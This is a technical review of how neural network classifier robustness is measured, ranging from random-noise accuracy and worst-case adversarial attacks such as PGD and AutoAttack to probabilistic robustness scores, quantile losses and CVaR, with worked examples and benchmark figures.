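# Probabilistic, quantile and norm-based measures of neural network robustness

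## What is measured at the two ends, random noise and the worst case?

A classifier is robust when small changes to its input leave its answer correct. Research on the robustness of neural networks grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give the wrong label. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

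Researchers mostly test robustness either by adding random noise to the inputs and counting how often the label stays correct, or by searching for the most harmful change within a size limit. The results can disagree almost completely. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an ordinarily trained network kept its correct labels under 97.64% of random perturbations, but a strong attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

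Other measures fall between these two ends. Some use the probability of failure near an input, and others use quantiles, tail averages or norms of the loss. Most start from a classifier, a loss, a set of allowed changes to the input and a probability distribution over those changes.

### Classifier, loss and perturbations

A classifier h takes an input x, such as an image stored as d pixel values, and returns one of K labels. A neural network does this by computing a score z for each label (the logit) and turning the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

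$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the label it gives the highest probability. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct label y. Cross-entropy is zero when p_y is 1 and has no upper limit. The cruder 0-1 loss equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

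The perturbation set Δ contains the changes δ that the test allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defenses against attacks, uses all changes whose size in some norm is at most a radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest shift in any single color value of a pixel. The radius for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, so every color value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The radius is meant to be small enough that no change in Δ alters the true label. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, since an image can also rotate, blur or change color.

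The worst case depends only on the perturbation set Δ, while an average also depends on the sampling distribution μ, which sets how likely each perturbation is. Uniform noise over the ball is a common choice, and Zhang and colleagues also test Gaussian and Laplace noise. However, an average over Gaussian noise has no meaningful worst case to compare it with, because the worst perturbation can lie arbitrarily far from x, as Rice, Bair and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021).

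### Three risks and three accuracies

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the clean, noise-averaged and worst-case risks in a common notation. With ℓ(x + δ, y) for the loss at the changed input, they are:

$$R_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)\big]\Big]$$

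$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In all three risks, the outer average is over inputs and their labels, which in practice means a test set. The risks differ only in how they treat the neighborhood around each input. Clean risk ignores it, noise-averaged risk takes the mean loss over it, and worst-case risk takes the highest loss in it.

With the 0-1 loss, one minus each risk is an accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that get the right label. For the other two it helps to define the failure probability of an input,

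$$p(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

Noise accuracy is one minus the average of p(x) over the test set. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs for which no perturbation in Δ gives a wrong label. An input that fails on one perturbation in a million therefore barely lowers noise accuracy but counts as a full error in adversarial accuracy.

The maximum error over a set of perturbations is never smaller than the mean error, so adversarial accuracy cannot exceed noise accuracy as long as μ stays inside Δ. Clean accuracy can be higher or lower than noise accuracy, because noise sometimes corrects a misclassification. Robey and colleagues report that one of their networks scored 80.69% on clean images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and 85.55% on noisy ones.

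### How testers estimate the two ends

Noise accuracy is easy to estimate. The tester draws perturbations from μ, runs the classifier on each and averages the results; Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image. For the worst case, Croce and colleagues note that computing adversarial accuracy exactly is NP-hard for these norm balls even with single-layer networks, so in practice testers use attacks, which search for perturbations that cause misclassification.

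The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference method. It starts at x or at a random point near it and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The update moves every pixel a step α in that direction, and the projection Π brings the result back into the allowed set if it has left. Testers usually repeat the run from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but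 acknowledged that isolated peaks with higher loss could exist.

PGD can nevertheless fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace the failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. In their test, dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

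Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Another looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the last uses only the classifier's outputs, without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

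These corrections all went in the same direction because a perturbation that produces a wrong label proves that the input is not robust, while a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. A harmful perturbation may exist that the attack did not try. The accuracy that survives an attack is therefore only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, and the highest loss found is a lower bound on the true maximum. For one hardened CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 50.86% after ten steps of PGD to 49.46% after twenty and 46.34% under AutoAttack, which tightened the upper bound. Certification methods give lower bounds on adversarial accuracy by proving that no perturbation in Δ can change the label. Croce and colleagues describe these bounds as often far too low.

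That hardened network came from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulate as choosing the network's weights to minimize R_worst. At each training step, an attack finds perturbations that raise the loss on the current images. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images.

Adversarial training affects accuracy differently under random noise and in the worst case. In Robey and colleagues' 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, a standard network was 94.38% accurate on clean images, 91.31% under uniform noise and 1.25% under the PGD attack. The adversarially trained network scored 84.38%, 84.15% and 47.07%, a gain of about 46 points against the attack and a loss of about seven under noise.

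Zhang and colleagues' more recent figures seem to contradict this because their noise score covers only images that the network already classifies correctly. Their adversarially trained network has a better noise score than the standard one (99.63% against 97.64%), but it classifies fewer clean images correctly (83.83% against 94.85%). Multiplying each noise score by the clean accuracy gives about 83.5% for the adversarially trained network and 92.6% for the standard one. This estimate leaves out images that the network gets right only when noise is added, but it is close to what Robey and colleagues found.

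### Two complaints

Rice and colleagues report that worst-case robustness has been criticized for focusing "too much" on the worst case, and average-case robustness for being "not robust enough". For a standard CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.03, they measured a mean cross-entropy of 0.453 under uniform noise and 18.142 under PGD. A loss of 18 means that the network gives the correct label a probability of about one in 65 million. Arguably, neither number describes the network's behavior near a typical image.

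Critics of the worst case object that it may depend on a negligible set of perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues already described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an input rarely finds. The gap between random and worst-case noise also grows with the number of input dimensions, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives a formula for this relation. Robey and colleagues argue that the maximum in R_worst treats likely and unlikely perturbations alike, so training on it overcompensates for rare events.

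Rice and colleagues refer here to effectively "measure zero" regions. Such regions still have some positive volume, because a network's outputs change continuously with its input. If one perturbation produces a clearly wrong label, its close neighbors do too. The concern is that this volume may be so tiny that noise would practically never land in it.

The complaint that the worst case is too rare to matter is a good one in benign settings but a weak one wherever an attacker has access to the input. Nobody chooses the sensor noise in a camera, but someone who wants to get a doctored image past a filter does not draw it from μ, and the rarity of a harmful perturbation offers no protection once a search has found it. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, similarly ties worst-case robustness to security, and the probability of failure to reliability and safety, where it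 can be enough to keep a risk below an accepted threshold.

The average is criticized for the opposite reason, that a region large enough to matter can still barely change the mean. As an artificial example, suppose the loss takes only three values around one input.

| Loss | Probability under μ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 | right |
| 1 | 0.01 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.001 | wrong |

With two classes, the predicted label is wrong whenever the cross-entropy loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, because the correct label then has a probability below one half. The mean loss is 0.989 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.119. The maximum loss is 10, and the failure probability is 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.011.

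A classifier with a constant loss of 0.119 across the whole neighborhood would never fail, but it would have the same mean as one that fails on about one perturbation in ninety. The maximum does not depend on the size of the worst region, so it would still be 10 if that region were a million times smaller. The failure probability reflects how large the bad regions are, but it counts a loss of 1 and a loss of 10 the same. It is also defined for a single input, and different ways of turning it into a score for a whole classifier give different results.

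### Older forms of the same idea

Tolerating a small probability of failure is a much older idea than adversarial examples. In operations research it goes back at least to Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. A planner who must respect some limit under uncertain conditions can demand that the plan hold in every possible case, or can allow violations "up to specified probability limits", as Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, put it. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, state the condition in its general form. With w for the decision and ξ for the random data, it reads:

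$$\mathbb{P}\big[F(w,\xi)\le 0\big]\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

Let w be the network's weights, ξ the perturbation δ, and F the loss minus 0.69. In the two-class case, the condition then requires that the failure probability at an input be at most α. In robustness research, α is called the tolerance and written ρ. An input has (ε, ρ)-probabilistic robustness if its failure probability p(x) within radius ε is at most ρ.

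Computer science arrived at a similar compromise in 2001 with smoothed analysis. Its first success was the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming that is fast in practice although contrived inputs make it extremely slow. Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compare three ways to measure its running time T. The worst case is the maximum of T(x) over all inputs, and the average case is the mean of T over random inputs. The smoothed version combines them:

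$$C_{\text{smooth}} = \max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[T(x+\sigma\|x\|r)\big]$$

Here r is random, typically Gaussian, and σ sets the size of the disturbance. A slow input counts against the algorithm only if its neighbors are also slow, and the simplex method runs in polynomial time by this measure. Spielman and Teng take the worst input and average over the perturbations around it, whereas the adversarial risk R_worst averages over inputs and takes the worst perturbation of each. Both fields reason about isolated bad points in the same way.

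Nemirovski and Shapiro also name two practical difficulties with a chance constraint. Using one requires knowing the probability distribution, which is not always easy, and where random simulation is the only way to check the constraint, it takes too much computation when α is small. Both difficulties also apply to classifiers, which have the further problem that μ is usually the tester's choice rather than a fact about the world.

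## How is the probability of failure near an input turned into a score?

A chance constraint on a classifier requires a definition of failure. Researchers proposed several between 2018 and 2022, mostly under the name "probabilistic robustness". The definitions differ in what they compare the perturbed output with and in whether they describe one input or the whole classifier.

### Failure at a single input

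Formal verification asks only whether any input in a region breaks a given rule. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed to measure the probability of breaking the rule instead. Let c be the label that the network gives the unperturbed input x, and z_k the logit of label k. Their margin function is

$$s(x') = \max_{k\neq c}\,\big[z_k(x') - z_c(x')\big].$$

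It is negative while c has the highest score and reaches zero when another label draws level. The failure probability at x is then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[s(x+\delta)\ge 0\big].$$

The margin also measures how close a harmless perturbation came to failing, and their algorithm for estimating rare failures relies on this. The function s can encode rules other than "keep the same label". In one of their examples, a network steers unmanned aircraft away from each other, and s ≥ 0 marks an event that causes a collision.

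Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, compute a guaranteed bound on such a probability rather than an estimate from samples. They take one rival label t at a time and look at its margin g_t = z_c − z_t, which is positive while c stays ahead of t. Existing verification methods supply a linear function g_t^L that never exceeds g_t inside the perturbation ball. Whenever the linear function is positive, the true margin is positive too, so

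$$\mathbb{P}\big[g_t(x+\delta)>0\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{P}\big[g_t^L(x+\delta)>0\big]=\gamma_L.$$

The right-hand side is manageable because we can write down or bound the distribution of a weighted sum of random pixel changes. By accepting a 0.01% chance of failure, Weng and colleagues could certify radii up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case method allowed on small networks, and up to 32.8% larger on large ones. But the formula covers only one rival class. With ten classes there are nine rivals, and if each has a 0.01% chance of overtaking c, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 0.09%.

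In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) count a perturbation as a failure only if it changes the label and the new label's confidence passes a threshold, such as 60%. They exclude less confident mistakes on the grounds that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low.

The choice of threshold can change the score a great deal. In the worked example, the highest confidence in any label other than the original one averaged 0.499 over 10,000 perturbed copies of an image, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The fitted normal curve puts 4.09% of perturbations above 0.6, which gives a robustness score of 95.91%. The same curve puts about 49% above 0.5, where another label has more than half of the total confidence and so becomes the network's answer. If every changed label counted as a failure, the score for this image would be at most 51%.

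### The original prediction or the true label

Webb et al., Weng et al. and Levy et al. all use the network's own prediction at x as the reference, so a network that gives every image the same label counts as perfectly robust. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, raised this problem and used the true label y instead. Their metric is the mean of p(x) over the data.

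On ten equally common classes, a network that always predicts the same class has a failure probability of 0% relative to its own predictions and 90% relative to the true labels. One could also compare predictions with the true label of the perturbed input, in case the perturbation changed what the image shows, but Wang and colleagues note that these labels are usually unavailable.

When the network classifies x correctly, its original prediction is the true label, so the two versions agree. This may be why papers switch between them without comment. Zhang and colleagues use the true label in their definition but explain it as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. The mismatch doesn't affect their benchmark, which computes these scores only on correctly classified inputs. However, Zhao restates the metric of Wang and colleagues with the original prediction in place of y, and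 in that form the constant network gets a perfect score again.

### Random pairs of inputs

A local definition leaves open which inputs to test. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, complain that testers choose them ad hoc, and define robustness over the whole data distribution D instead. With f for the network's vector of outputs, k for a constant, and this report's symbols for the radius and the tolerance, their condition is:

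$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'\sim D}\Big[\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\;\Big|\;\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\Big]\;\ge\;1-\rho$$

If two random inputs are close, their outputs must also be close with probability at least 1 − ρ. There is no sampling distribution μ, because both inputs come from the data distribution.

This condition limits how much the output values change, which doesn't determine whether the label changes. If k = 10 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, no output may differ by more than 0.1 between them. A two-class network whose confidence in "cat" drops from 52% to 48% satisfies the condition, even though its label changes. If the confidence drops from 99% to 70% instead, the network violates the condition but still answers "cat".

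Conditioning on close pairs is also awkward for images, because two photographs drawn independently will practically never lie within 8/255 of each other in every color value. The definition looks better suited to inputs with few dimensions, such as readings from a few sensors. Mangal and colleagues published it as a proposal while they were still implementing it.

### A tolerance for each input

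Robey and colleagues return to single inputs and true labels. They define the classifier's risk as the share of inputs that violate (ε, ρ)-probabilistic robustness, the condition p(x) ≤ ρ. An input that fails on 2% of perturbations therefore counts as a full error at ρ = 0.01 and as no error at ρ = 0.05.

The definition has a loophole, which Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) describe in *It begins with a boundary*. It never checks x itself. If the network mislabels x but gets nearly all of its neighbors right, p(x) is below ρ and x counts as robust. Bungert and colleagues construct a classifier for just two data points that gets one of them wrong and still has zero risk. Their repair is to pass an input only if h(x) = y and p(x) ≤ ρ. (Whether misclassified clean inputs should enter the score at all is a separate choice, and it affects how trained networks compare.)

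The papers also use the same Greek letters for different things.

| Work | Reference for a failure | Scope | Radius | Allowed failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | original prediction | one input | ε | no fixed symbol |
| Weng and colleagues | original prediction | one input | ε | 1 − γ_L |
| Levy and Katz | original prediction, confident errors only | one input | ε | no fixed symbol |
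| Mangal and colleagues | output at a nearby input | data distribution | δ | ε |
| Wang and colleagues | true label | data distribution | no fixed symbol | no fixed symbol |
| Robey and colleagues | true label | one input, then the share of inputs | ε | ρ |
| Zhang and colleagues | true label | one input, then both kinds of average | γ | ρ |

The letter ε is a radius in most of these papers but a failure probability in the paper by Mangal and colleagues, so a reader needs to know which definition applies to interpret a statement such as "robust at ε = 0.01". Robey and colleagues use δ for the perturbation, Mangal and colleagues for the radius, and Levy and Katz for the confidence threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) uses δ for both the failure probability that a regulator accepts and the confidence threshold of RoMA. Webb and colleagues use ρ for a setting of their sampling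 algorithm.

### Two ways of combining inputs

Given a failure probability for each of n test inputs, there are two common ways to get a single score:

$$\text{mean PR}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i)\qquad\qquad \text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[p(x_i)\le\rho\big]$$

Mean PR is the average probability that a random perturbation does not cause a failure. If every test input is included, it is the same as noise accuracy. *gRoMA* (2023), an extension of RoMA, computes the same kind of average separately for each class. ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of inputs for which p(x) is below the tolerance ρ. It needs more computation than mean PR, because the tester must draw many perturbations around each input to check this. Wang and colleagues found that one perturbation per input is often enough for mean PR, since the errors cancel across a large dataset.

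The two scores can differ completely. For example, model A might fail on 1% of the perturbations of every input, while model B fails on every perturbation of 1% of inputs and never on the rest.

| | Mean PR | ProbAcc(0.005) | ProbAcc(0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Model B | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Mean PR does not distinguish the two models. ProbAcc is much higher for B at a tolerance of ρ = 0.005 but slightly higher for A at ρ = 0.02. The ranking reverses at ρ = 0.01, where all of A's inputs start to pass.

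Which model is better depends on the use. If each input arrives once with one random perturbation, both make the same number of mistakes. If the system can take several independent readings of the same object, A is much better, because a majority vote over three readings lowers its error rate from 1% to about 0.03% but leaves B's at 1%. But B's failures all fall on a fixed group of inputs, which a developer might be able to identify and send to a person.

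Wang and colleagues give a medical example that favors the average. One network is fully robust on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. A second network withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is fully robust on far fewer scans. They prefer the second network because the first would misdiagnose many patients. ProbAcc with a small ρ could easily rank the first higher, since the second network's 5% of failures may be spread thinly over all the scans.

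### What one score implies about the other

The scores do constrain each other. If p(x) > ρ, then p(x) is larger than ρ, and otherwise it is at least zero, so ρ · 𝟙[p(x) > ρ] ≤ p(x) for every input. Averaging both sides over the test set gives ρ(1 − ProbAcc(ρ)) ≤ 1 − mean PR, or

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\text{mean PR}}{\rho}.$$

This is Markov's inequality applied to the failure probability. The probability of not failing is at least 1 − ρ for inputs within the tolerance and may be zero for the others, which gives a bound in the other direction, mean PR ≥ (1 − ρ) · ProbAcc(ρ).

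For models A and B at ρ = 0.005, the Markov bound is 1 − 0.01/0.005 = −1, which says nothing. The bound is only useful when ρ is well above the average failure probability. The measurements of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03 show how loose it is in practice:

| Network | Mean PR | ρ | Markov lower bound | Measured ProbAcc(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.64% | 0.1 | 76.4% | 95.04% |
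| | | 0.05 | 52.8% | 93.48% |
| | | 0.01 | none | 89.82% |
| Adversarial training | 99.63% | 0.1 | 96.3% | 99.05% |
| | | 0.05 | 92.6% | 98.73% |
| | | 0.01 | 63.0% | 98.01% |

The measured values are far above the bound because failures are concentrated on a few images. For the ordinary network, 4.96% of images have a failure probability above 10%. These images would account for at least 47% of all failures even if every other image failed as often as its place in the table allows. Real networks thus resemble model B more than model A, and a mean PR of 97.64% does not reveal the group of images on which the network often fails under noise.

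### Where a tolerance could come from

Webb and colleagues justify allowing a nonzero failure probability by saying that most applications have "some acceptable level of risk". If so, the application should determine ρ. Robey and colleagues instead chose ρ by cross-validation and reported ProbAcc at ρ = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

Safety engineering uses much smaller numbers. Levy and Katz cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operational hour for extremely improbable failures in aviation. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), an image classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car whose acceptable failure rate is once in 10⁹.

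Converting a rate per hour into a rate per image makes the gap wider. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every misclassification were a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ per image. A tolerance of 0.01 per image would permit 1,080 errors an hour.

Few systems depend on a single image in this way. Zhao argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that engineers must work out case by case what the system's limit implies for the network. He also notes that systems that run continuously have a failure rate per hour, whereas systems that act on request, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, have a probability of failure per demand.

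One minus mean PR corresponds to failure per demand, provided that inputs and perturbations occur as often in the test as in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) builds a reliability measure on this analogy, with an explicit model of how often each kind of input occurs. ProbAcc is harder to connect to a failure rate. The adversarially trained network in the table has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 98.01%, but this score doesn't limit how often the other 1.99% of images fail. Setting ρ to an acceptable failure rate is therefore not enough, because that rate also has to limit the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds ρ.

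Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. Engineers would then test whether a system meets the limit, without needing access to its internals. Levy and Perl observe that no major regulatory framework, including the EU AI Act, currently specifies such a probability. An advantage of their scheme over cross-validation is that it makes the tolerance a public decision about risk.

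### The attacker who searches

The obvious objection to any tolerance for harmful perturbations is that an attacker can search for them, even if they are rare. How much protection a small p(x) offers depends on how the attacker searches. An attacker who can only try random perturbations succeeds within N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001, that is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. Limiting the number of attempts would be a real defense against this attacker.

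A high PR does not protect a network against an attacker who can follow gradients. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on uniform noise and measured a mean PR of 99.12%. Twenty random perturbations per image would change the network's prediction on at most 20 × 0.88%, or about 18%, of the images it classifies correctly, but twenty steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.05%.

Most proponents reply that they never meant to measure security. Levy and Katz assume "non-malicious adversaries", such as scratches on a camera lens or disrupted communication, and argue that a widely deployed aerospace system will encounter these more often than a crafted attack. Wang and colleagues write that their framework is "not a replacement for adversarial risk", and Levy and Perl state that their certificate does not cover malicious attacks. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in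 Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), a German standard from 2020 also distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use.

This reply is convincing for sensor noise if μ resembles the noise the sensor produces, but it does not cover every use of the measure. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the margin definition of Webb and colleagues, calls the result the probability of a successful attack, and equates a lower value with better "intrinsic security". This interpretation is correct only for attackers whose perturbations follow the sampling distribution.

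Some attackers can do more than add random noise but less than a full gradient attack, for instance because they must alter a physical object. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defense that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every input. Its adversarial accuracy would still be 0%, but it could hamper an attacker who finds perturbations hard to craft.

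Olivier and Raj regard the tolerance of Robey and colleagues as "non-adversarial" and propose a different measure, adversarial sparsity. For the ℓ∞ norm, they fix a random perturbation of the maximum allowed size, let a PGD attack change only m randomly chosen pixel values of it, and record the smallest m at which the attack succeeds. A larger m means harmful perturbations are rarer. They applied this measure to defenses that stronger attacks had already defeated, and found that most of them had not made harmful perturbations rarer.

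## What do quantiles and CVaR of the loss add?

A failure probability depends on a rule that sorts perturbations into failures and successes, and it counts all failures equally. Testers compute quantiles and tail averages directly from the loss for each input, then average them over the test set.

### A maximum that a few perturbations may exceed

The highest loss around an input x is the smallest number t that no perturbation exceeds:

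$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(x+\delta,y)=\min\big\{t:\ \ell(x+\delta,y)\le t\ \text{ for all }\delta\in\Delta\big\}$$

Robey and colleagues relax the words "for all". Their bound may fail on a set of perturbations, as long as that set has a probability of at most ρ under the sampling distribution μ:

$$Q_\rho(x)=\min\big\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)>u\big]\le\rho\big\}$$

This is the ρ-quantile loss, which Robey and colleagues call the ρ-essential supremum and which is known in finance as value at risk (VaR). Here ρ is measured from the top of the distribution, so the 0.05-quantile loss is what most statisticians would call the 95th percentile. At ρ = 0 it becomes the essential supremum, which ignores only sets of probability zero.

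In the earlier example, the input's loss is 0.1 with probability 0.989, 1 with probability 0.01 and 10 with probability 0.001. The loss therefore exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.011. This is within a tolerance of ρ = 0.05, so the quantile loss is 0.1. If the tolerance is lowered to ρ = 0.01, 0.011 is above it and the quantile loss rises to 1.

With the 0-1 loss, Q_ρ is 1 if p(x) > ρ and 0 otherwise, so its average over the test set is 1 − ProbAcc(ρ). With cross-entropy and two classes, Q_ρ is above ln 2 (about 0.69) exactly when p(x) > ρ. We can therefore use the cross-entropy quantile to check whether the network passes the ProbAcc test at x, and by what margin. For example, a value of 0.1 means that the network gives the correct label at least 90% confidence on all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations.

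The quantile loss does not measure how large the losses in that remaining share are. If the loss of 10 in the example rose to 1,000, the quantile loss at ρ = 0.01 would still be 1.

Researchers in finance met this problem much earlier. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) lists further defects of value at risk, including that it is hard to minimize and that the value at risk of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate values. The same can happen with classifiers. Suppose two networks have zero loss around an input except on separate regions of probability 0.04 each, where the loss is 1. At ρ = 0.05 both have a quantile loss of 0. The average of their losses is 0.5 on a region of probability 0.08, so its quantile loss is 0.5.

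### The mean of the worst share

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, replaces the threshold of the tail with its average. CVaR at tail ρ is the mean loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. For the example at ρ = 0.05, the worst 5% consists of all the perturbations with losses of 10 and 1 and enough of the harmless ones to fill the remaining 3.9%:

$$\frac{0.001\times10+0.01\times1+0.039\times0.1}{0.05}=0.478$$

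At ρ = 0.01, the tail consists of the 0.1% of perturbations with a loss of 10 and nearly all of those with a loss of 1, so the CVaR is (0.001 × 10 + 0.009 × 1)/0.01 = 1.9. Raising the loss of 10 to 1,000 would raise this CVaR to 100.9.

Finding the worst share seems to require finding the quantile first. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that a single minimization yields both. Writing (z)₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, their formula is

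$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(x)=\min_{\alpha\in\mathbb{R}}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[(\ell(x+\delta,y)-\alpha)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The number α is a trial threshold. Raising α slightly adds the same amount to the first term and reduces the excess of every loss above α, so the slope of the expression is 1 − P[ℓ > α]/ρ. The expression falls while more than a fraction ρ of the losses exceed α and rises once less than that fraction do, so its minimum is at the quantile loss. In the example with ρ = 0.01, the expression equals 1.99 at α = 0.1, 1.9 at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 2.

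The slope never decreases as α grows, because P[ℓ > α] cannot rise. The expression is therefore convex in α, so any local minimum is also a global one and simple descent can find it. Robey and colleagues use this in their training algorithm, which samples perturbations around each image, then raises α if more than a fraction ρ of the sampled losses exceed it and lowers α otherwise.

Inserting α = Q_ρ(x) also shows why CVaR bounds the quantile loss from above:

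$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(x)=Q_\rho(x)+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[(\ell(x+\delta,y)-Q_\rho(x))_+\big]\;\ge\;Q_\rho(x)$$

The second term is the part that the quantile leaves out, the average amount by which the tail overshoots its threshold.

CVaR is also convex in the loss, so the CVaR of an average of two losses is never above the average of their CVaRs. For the two networks that fail on separate regions, CVaR at ρ = 0.05 is 0.8 for each network and 0.5 for the averaged loss. Robey and colleagues cite Nemirovski and Shapiro for the result that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile loss. However, a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so only the search for α is easy, and training the network remains as hard as before.

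### Losses that come in lumps

Papers often describe CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above the quantile. Robey and colleagues use this description for continuous distributions. Rockafellar and Uryasev first assumed that no single loss value has positive probability, then extended the theory to discrete losses in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

When this condition fails, the conditional expectation can differ from CVaR. In the running example at ρ = 0.05, the quantile loss is 0.1 and every perturbation has at least that loss, so the conditional expectation is the overall mean of 0.119, while the correct CVaR is 0.478. At ρ = 0.01, the conditional expectation is 0.02/0.011, or about 1.82, while the correct CVaR is 1.9. The minimization formula gives the correct value in both cases.

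The 0-1 loss is as lumpy as a loss can be. Bungert and colleagues work out its CVaR from the minimization formula. The expression is piecewise linear with kinks at α = 0 and α = 1, where it equals p(x)/ρ and 1, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(x)=\min\Big\{\frac{p(x)}{\rho},\,1\Big\}.$$

An input with a failure probability above the tolerance counts as a full error, as in ProbAcc, but an input below it counts as a fraction of an error. Model A from the earlier comparison, which fails on 1% of the perturbations of every input, has a perfect ProbAcc at ρ = 0.02 but an average CVaR of 0.5, because each input's failure probability is half the tolerance. Model B, whose failures all fall on 1% of the inputs, has an average CVaR of 0.01 at any ρ.

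The average CVaR always lies between the two quantities that the Markov bound compares, 1 − ProbAcc(ρ) and (1 − mean PR)/ρ.

Bungert and colleagues carry over their repair for misclassified inputs by scoring each input by the larger of its clean loss and its CVaR.

### Does the size of a loss mean anything?

The argument for using CVaR instead of the quantile is that CVaR depends on how large the losses in the tail are. This is clearly an advantage in finance, where a loss of ten million is ten times as bad as a loss of one million. It is less clearly an advantage for cross-entropy. In the two-class example, losses of 1 and 10 both mean a wrong label. The larger loss means that the network is more confident in its mistake, giving the correct label a probability of 0.005% instead of 37%.

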